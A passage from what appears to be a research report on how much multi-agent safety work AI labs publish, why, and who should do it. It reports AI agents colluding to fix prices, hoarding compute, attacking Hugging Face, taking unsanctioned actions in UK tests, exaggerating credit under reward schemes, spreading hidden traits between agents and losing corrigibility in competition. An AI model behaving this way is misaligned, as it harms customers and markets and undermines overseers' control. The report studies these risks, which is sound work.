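| Strict, without the unclear cases | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strict, with the unclear cases | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Broader | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Broader, with borderline subjects | 6 | 5 | 1 | 11 |

The last two totals are one lower than the sum of their rows because the report by Hammond and colleagues has co-authors from both DeepMind and Anthropic.

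The broader rule raises the counts for Anthropic and DeepMind most. OpenAI has only one work under any version of the rule, an account of an accident. The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues has no OpenAI author, so it still doesn't count.

The broader rule raises the number of works from two to eight, but it would also raise the total number of safety works by adding posts from the labs' websites and every university-led safety paper with a lab co-author. Eight works would be 4% of a total of 200, or 2% of 400. They would exceed 10% only if the total were below 80, which is fewer than Arb Research's incomplete lists suggest for the period. The share under the broader rule could therefore be about the same as under the strict one.

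DeepMind also benefits from the rule, which gives a company full credit for a work even if only some of its authors work there. Hammond and colleagues' report counts as a whole work for DeepMind, though only seven of its 44 authors work at the company. Willis and colleagues' paper also counts in full, though only one of its four authors works at DeepMind, and that author also works at King's College London. If each company received credit in proportion to its authors, as in Strauss and colleagues' method, DeepMind's total would fall from four works to about 2.3.

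A fair comparison requires applying the looser rules to the earlier period too, which would add the four DeepMind-linked papers from the survey's 31 months. The newer period has eight works in 21 months, about three times the earlier rate. This ratio is rough because neither list is complete and the older papers were mostly about cooperation and games.

Most of the increase comes from Anthropic, which has gone from no works that Delaney and colleagues could name to four. DeepMind has four works in each period, or six in the newer one if the borderline subjects count. Including them is fairer because the older four relate only loosely to safety. Per year, DeepMind has gone from about 1.5 works to between 2.3 and 3.4.

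### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft, which the 2024 survey left out, has since studied how agents behave in markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which some agents act for consumers and others for businesses. The agents search for a suitable partner, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete a transaction.

The simulation uses invented consumers and businesses. The researchers measure how much the participants gain, how easily someone can manipulate the agents, and whether the agents' choices are biased. The software is open source, so other researchers can change the market's design and run their own tests. This is close to what Tomašev and colleagues ask for in proposing supervised markets, though a simulation doesn't show that safeguards would work on the open internet.

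The study would be another unclear case under the strict rules. Its title has no safety term, so anyone repeating the survey would find it only through a link on Microsoft's website. It is only partly about what could go wrong, since it also examines how well the market works.

A second work has a much weaker connection to the company. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 types of failure in simulated groups. The three lead authors are at the University of Notre Dame, and one of the 15 authors is at Microsoft Research. The paper therefore doesn't count for Microsoft under the first-author rule, but it does under the broader one. IBM and Cohere, with one author each, could also claim it under the broader rule. Microsoft's proportional credit would be about 7%.

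The experiments are relevant to multi-agent safety. In one, several agents compete for a small supply of cheap computing time and can pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Some agents repeatedly pay the fee to capture the cheap supply, which leaves others with slow or unaffordable service. The researchers vary the fee to see how it affects this behaviour. In another, sellers' agents keep prices high without an explicit channel for coordinating, much as Claude agents did in Anthropic's pricing game.

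Huang and colleagues found that warnings against collusion, or instructions to be fair, often failed when agents still benefited from exploiting others and nothing in the environment prevented it. Other groups failed without any selfish motive. A majority could gradually override an expert, even when the moderating agent had initially opposed the majority's view. Agents also dropped plans that met the required standards once a supposed authority preferred something else.

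Groups did worst when their roles were moderately ambiguous. They followed instructions when roles were very clear and worked out their own arrangements when roles were very vague, but with partial instructions the two approaches conflicted.

Huang and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these risks by themselves. Their finding about warnings supports a narrower claim, that telling agents to behave well is often not enough. It does not show how much training could help, and Anthropic's results with Opus 4.5 suggest that a better model can sometimes make a team much safer.

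Adding Microsoft would raise the strict count by at most one and the broader count from eight to ten. It would also add Microsoft's other safety papers to the total, so the share might not rise.

Meta adds nothing to either count. One major contributor to Hammond and colleagues' report is at Meta AI, but the broader rule already includes that report. Strauss and colleagues reported a lack of agent safety research at Meta and Microsoft too, but their data ends before the two Microsoft works came out.

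xAI has no work in the selection and was not among the companies Strauss and colleagues examined. It may have published something relevant that a proper search would find, as may Meta, so neither company's result is good evidence of neglect.

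## Do the labs have reason to do this work themselves?

A lab that publishes little research on multi-agent safety may have little to gain from doing it. Delaney and colleagues examined what a company stands to gain from each kind of safety research, partly because some research stays unpublished. In 2024 they judged that the labs had mixed reasons to study interacting agents, and that these reasons would probably not grow much stronger. The reasons have since grown stronger for teams of agents that belong to one company, but much less so for agents with different owners.

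### Blame, rules and useful products

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for companies to do safety research: it can protect their reputation, help them comply with regulation, or make their products more useful. They left out the values of staff and leaders because it is hard to tell how values affect the choice of research topics, and because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise.

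For multi-agent safety, they thought the first two incentives were weak. People can trace harm caused by a single system to its developer, but when several systems interact to cause harm, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each developer has less reason to fear for its reputation. The same uncertainty makes it hard to write effective rules. Usefulness was the exception, since customers will value agents that interact and cooperate well.

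If different labs had built the two sellers' agents in the earlier example, each lab could truthfully say that its agent had followed the seller's instructions. A regulator would then have to divide the blame among two sellers and two labs, none of whom had planned the result.

Delaney and colleagues add that developers might have to work together to test whether their systems interact safely. This takes time, might expose trade secrets and could raise antitrust concerns. They don't think the legal problem is impossible to overcome, because companies are already allowed to cooperate in some ways that benefit the public, such as setting standards.

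They predicted that the subject would become more relevant as companies built more autonomous agents, but did not expect incentives to shift strongly towards it. They thought progress might be slow without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or universities. They were more optimistic about controlling untrusted AIs, the other category with no papers, and expected the labs to do somewhat more of that work.

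### The forecast after two years of deployment

The labs have a stronger commercial reason to do this work now that they sell products in which agents delegate to one another. A coding tool whose subagents misreport their progress will lose customers. Anderson expects that as labs prepare agents for bigger tasks, they will train them in larger and more complex groups. A lab that does this has to find out how such groups fail.

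But customers reward safety only when a failure hurts them. A seller whose agent joins a cartel may welcome the result, at least until a regulator investigates. Wanting to make agents useful to customers therefore gives labs good reason to study miscoordination within a team, but little reason to study collusion against outsiders.

Labs' reputational reason to do this work has changed most where one lab owns all the agents. All the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so it was easy to tell whose they were. OpenAI had to publish a long account of its mistakes and pause some of its training. A failure by a group of agents can evidently embarrass their developer as much as a failure by a single model.

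Responsibility was less clear in the UK tests, because Anthropic had built Mythos 5, the model behind most of the unsanctioned actions, but AISI was running it. Even when all the models in a group come from one company, the developer and the operator can share the blame.

The incidents can't have prompted all of the newer research. DeepMind's paper on distributional safety came out in December 2025 and Anthropic's paper on teams of Claude agents in April 2026, both before the attack. Commercial use of agents and the interest of particular researchers are more likely reasons.

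The US standards agency NIST has begun to address the problem of tracing agents. In February 2026 it announced an initiative on agent standards that prioritises identity, authorisation and security, according to *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents that run continuously. A reliable identity would link an agent to its owner, but would not by itself settle who is at fault. Reid and colleagues point out that some harmful outcomes have no single point of failure, because the behaviour exists only in the interaction between agents.

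Agents with different owners have begun to interact in public. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. Far fewer may have been active, since Papadopoulos and colleagues put the peak number of interacting agents in the tens of thousands. Business use is less advanced. Reid and colleagues expect more contact between different organisations' agents as the protocols that connect them mature, but outside coding, few of the companies they consulted had deliberately connected even their own agents to each other.

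The forecast was thus too pessimistic about single-principal settings and has been more accurate about multi-principal ones. OpenAI's response to the attack fits this pattern, because it focuses on the company's own agents. Anthropic's work fits less well, because although many of its experiments involve teams with a shared task, the company also studied competing sellers and a market between employees.

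The three incentives don't explain DeepMind's work on multi-agent risk. Its researchers have written mainly about markets where agents serve different owners, and the incentives are weakest there. Several of them had worked on cooperation for years before agents became a business, so personal interest may explain their work better than company strategy does. Delaney and colleagues left out personal interest, and research that depends on it could stop if a few people changed jobs.

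### What 53 experts would fund

Weak incentives would matter little if the research were unimportant. The best evidence on how specialists rate it is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), published by the same think tank as the 2024 survey. *Expert Survey* asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical research from a list of 105.

The experts scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the areas.

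| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 |
| 11 | Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 |
| 17 | Detecting and preventing collusion and emergent collective behaviour | 4.43 | 3.80 |
| 18 | Network effects and destabilising dynamics in agent ecosystems | 4.33 | 3.83 |

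Every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30. The only other category with all its areas in the top 30 was tests of specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Human feedback, the labs' largest category in the 2024 survey, includes debate, which ranked 32nd, and a related method called iterated distillation and amplification, which ranked 47th.

The ranking is less reliable than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, so the multi-agent areas ranked in the top 30 of the remaining 76. Each score in the table comes from only five to seven people. If one of the seven people who rated the importance of multi-agent metrics had scored it one point lower, the area would have fallen from seventh to tenth.

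Those few people may also have favoured their own subject. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had published in the areas on the list, and asked them to rate only the areas they knew, so multi-agent researchers probably rated multi-agent research. Specialists in other areas could favour their own work too, which reduces the bias in the ranking but doesn't remove it, because some groups may be more enthusiastic than others. Nobody can check whether this happened, because the survey was anonymous.

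The results are also weak evidence about who should do the work. The question about tractability was meant to help outside funders, and O'Brien and colleagues advise them to pay for multi-agent testbeds. The 2026 funding call supports similar projects, but its $10 million must cover the whole field, whereas the experts were judging that amount for each area separately. A high rank is evidence that more work is needed, but a lab could reasonably reply that others are now doing more.

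### What only a developer can do

The labs' strongest reason to do this work themselves is that they control training. Reid and colleagues list two sources of group failure that begin in training. Developers train models mainly to serve one user, so an agent that deals with several parties may pass information from one to another. Developers also train models to be agreeable, which can lead a group of agents to adopt a shared opinion without checking it. Customers can reduce the damage by limiting what each agent sees, but they can't retrain a proprietary model from scratch.

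Future training could add problems that nobody outside a lab would see until release. Anderson considers a scheme in which several agents work on a task and the developer rewards each according to its contribution. An agent could get more reward by exaggerating its share, letting others do the work, or hiding its methods so that others can't build on them. If their messages are limited in length, agents might also learn to communicate in shorthand that people can't read.

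Adding another model to penalise agents for claiming false credit might not help. If false claims still earn a high reward whenever they go unnoticed, training will favour agents that make them more subtly. A lab could look for this by comparing agents before and after such training. To do the same, an outsider would need the intermediate versions of the model, which labs rarely share.

Limited access also hinders research on finished models. IAPS, the think tank that ran the expert survey, recommends that governments encourage companies to waive fees for poorer research organisations. Waivers would help a university run a thousand copies of a released model, but they would not let it examine a model still in training or one that its developer has withdrawn, such as the OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face.

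A company with sole access may not be the best judge of its own products. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to design safety tests that are too easy to pass. In discussing experiments with deliberately deceptive models, they also suggest that a company may face greater legal liability once it has shown that its product could be unsafe. The same could apply to a lab that shows its agents fix prices. Anthropic published such a result anyway, but another company's lawyers might advise against running the experiment.

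These concerns are a good argument for giving outsiders access and letting them choose some of the tests. But the labs still have to do the work that involves training, because an outside group that discovers agents obey one another too readily can't change how the next model learns.

### Should one agent come first?

A lab could accept all this and still put multi-agent work second because nobody yet knows how to make a single agent reliably safe. DeepMind's 2025 safety strategy shows this priority in practice by covering misaligned models and leaving out structural risks. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), which proposes defences for agents in use, also treats model alignment as the foundation. However, it presents group defences as a complement and does not suggest postponing them.

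The argument has support. Reid and colleagues, who call for governing whole systems of agents, also write that governing one agent is still an unsolved problem, and progress on it helps groups too. Suppose ten agents work in a chain, each passes on correct work 95% of the time, and none catches another's mistakes. The chain succeeds about 60% of the time. If each agent improves to 99%, the chain succeeds about 90% of the time, without any research on groups.

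The example works because everyone in the chain wants the same result and any error is a defect. Collusion is different because more capable and obedient pricing agents may be better at keeping prices high. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) explains why the problem extends to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown. A group can lack this property even if every member has it.

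Agrawal and colleagues build on an earlier mathematical model of one agent and one person, in which an agent that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to let the person decide. They prove that this reason can disappear when several agents interact strategically.

In a simplified example, which is not theirs, an agent can close a deal that is equally likely to earn its owner 10 or cost its owner 4. If the agent closes the deal at once, the owner gains 3 on average. If it asks first, the owner approves the deal only when it is good and gains 5 on average, so the agent does better by asking.

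Suppose two agents with different owners want the same deal, and the first to act gets it. If both are equally fast, each has an even chance.

| | B asks first | B acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| A asks first | 2.5 for each owner | 0 for A's owner, 3 for B's |
| A acts at once | 3 for A's owner, 0 for B's | 1.5 for each owner |

Each owner gains more if their agent acts at once, whatever the other agent does. So neither agent asks for permission, and each owner ends up with 1.5 when they could have had 2.5. Tested alone, either agent would have asked for permission.

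The result is theoretical and concerns agents that maximise a payoff. It holds under conditions that Agrawal and colleagues identify, so it does not apply to every group. A lab could also train its agents to ask permission even when asking puts them at a disadvantage, though an owner who kept losing deals might switch to an agent less willing to wait. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a lab can make a single agent safe and then expect groups of agents to be safe.

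The proof by Agrawal and colleagues is weaker as an argument that the labs must do this research themselves, because a proof needs no access to unreleased models. The researchers list affiliations with universities, research programmes and the Cooperative AI Foundation, but none with a frontier lab.

Work on single agents and work on many agents also partly overlap. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. An agent that took "GO" on a message board as authorisation was submissive in this sense. Teaching a model to recognise who has legitimate authority is work on a single agent, but the lab has to include other agents in training or testing to find out whether it has succeeded.

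### How far will simple fixes go?

Some group failures may need little research from anyone. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. They recommend having agents fill in forms instead of sending one another free text, which is fairly easy to do.

In one example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a short written request to a booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had sent a form instead, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would have been empty, and the booking agent would have asked for the missing details. A lab's customer can set up such a form without help from the lab that trained the model.

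The *Mind Viruses* experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues provide further evidence that simple fixes can work, since a short warning stopped nearly all the spread of unwanted ideas. The researchers also tested whether an idea could spread beyond one team. Agents exchanged messages in pairs, then lost their memory of the conversation except for what they had saved in files. Each newly converted agent then met others, for up to ten steps.

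Many ideas kept spreading but lost their content. One began as a claim that AI agents depend on American technology and ended as a note about the type of computer system they were running on. The versions that survived best often included an instruction to copy the text word for word, which might also make them easier to detect, because a filter can search for repeated text. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe such ideas as fragile, somewhat costly to construct and relatively easy to defend against, although they expect larger and more capable groups of agents to strain the defences more.

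*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker et al., 2026) studies another route, which builds on subliminal learning, where one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, an affected agent can shift the dispositions of the agents it talks to without any of them noticing. Anderson thinks this would be much harder to filter or monitor than open persuasion. A warning to beware of strange new ideas would probably do little against messages that don't contain any.

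The two studies concern different routes, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest a rough division of responsibility. Companies that use agents can add warnings and forms. Defending a model against hidden signals may require changes to its training or internal workings, which would leave more of the job to developers. People outside the labs are also working on this kind of spread. For example, the US defence research agency DARPA partly funded *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026).

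Simple fixes also have less effect when agents gain from the bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that warnings against collusion often failed in that situation. A form that gives a booking agent the information it lacks wouldn't give a pricing agent a reason to charge less.

### Safety research that makes groups more capable

Research on coordination could also help agents do harm. A method that stops agents from losing one another's messages could make them better at hacking as well as accounting. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capability research. Their example is training on human ratings, which researchers first developed for safety but which also made chatbots much more helpful.

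Anderson says that current models rarely connect findings from different fields unless prompted, even when they know both. One agent can prompt another to make these connections, and the group may then combine several small flaws into a serious attack.

The labs have commercial reasons to improve coordination among AI agents. Anthropic already reports how much faster teams of its agents finish a task. If its safety researchers avoided the subject, the company would probably still make these teams more capable but would know less about how they go wrong.

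The objection applies more to some projects than others. Training agents to share information and divide work adds much more to what a group can do than measuring how often agents collude or finding a way to stop a whole group at once. A lab worried about misuse could favour the second kind of project and withhold details that would help attackers, although withholding them would make the lab's claims harder for outsiders to check.

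### Other developers' agents

The last argument against relying on the labs is that no lab controls the agents its own agents will meet. DeepMind gives the same argument for supporting outside research. Reid and colleagues note that some protections on the open internet depend on public infrastructure that no single company runs.

Some of the decisions are also not technical. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* observes that resolving a conflict between an agent's principals involves choosing whose interests come first. If a lab trained its agents to split every disputed resource equally, it would set a policy for millions of customers who never agreed to it. Courts, regulators and the agents' owners have a better claim to make that choice.

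But a lab can study rivals' agents more easily than Delaney and colleagues feared, because it can pay for access to released models like any other customer. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested models from several companies, and Andon Labs regularly puts competitors' models in the same simulated market. Neither required a joint project between the developers. However, this access doesn't include the instructions, tools and memory that a rival's customers give their agents, or models the rival hasn't released yet.

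Labs would have to cooperate to test their unreleased models together, and a neutral organisation could make that easier. AISI, for example, already tests models from more than one developer. Two labs could each give it a model before release, and it could run them in the same market or on a shared task. Neither lab would need to see the other's model, which would reduce the risk to trade secrets, and each could receive only the results about its own model. The labs would still have to supply the models early enough to act on the results.
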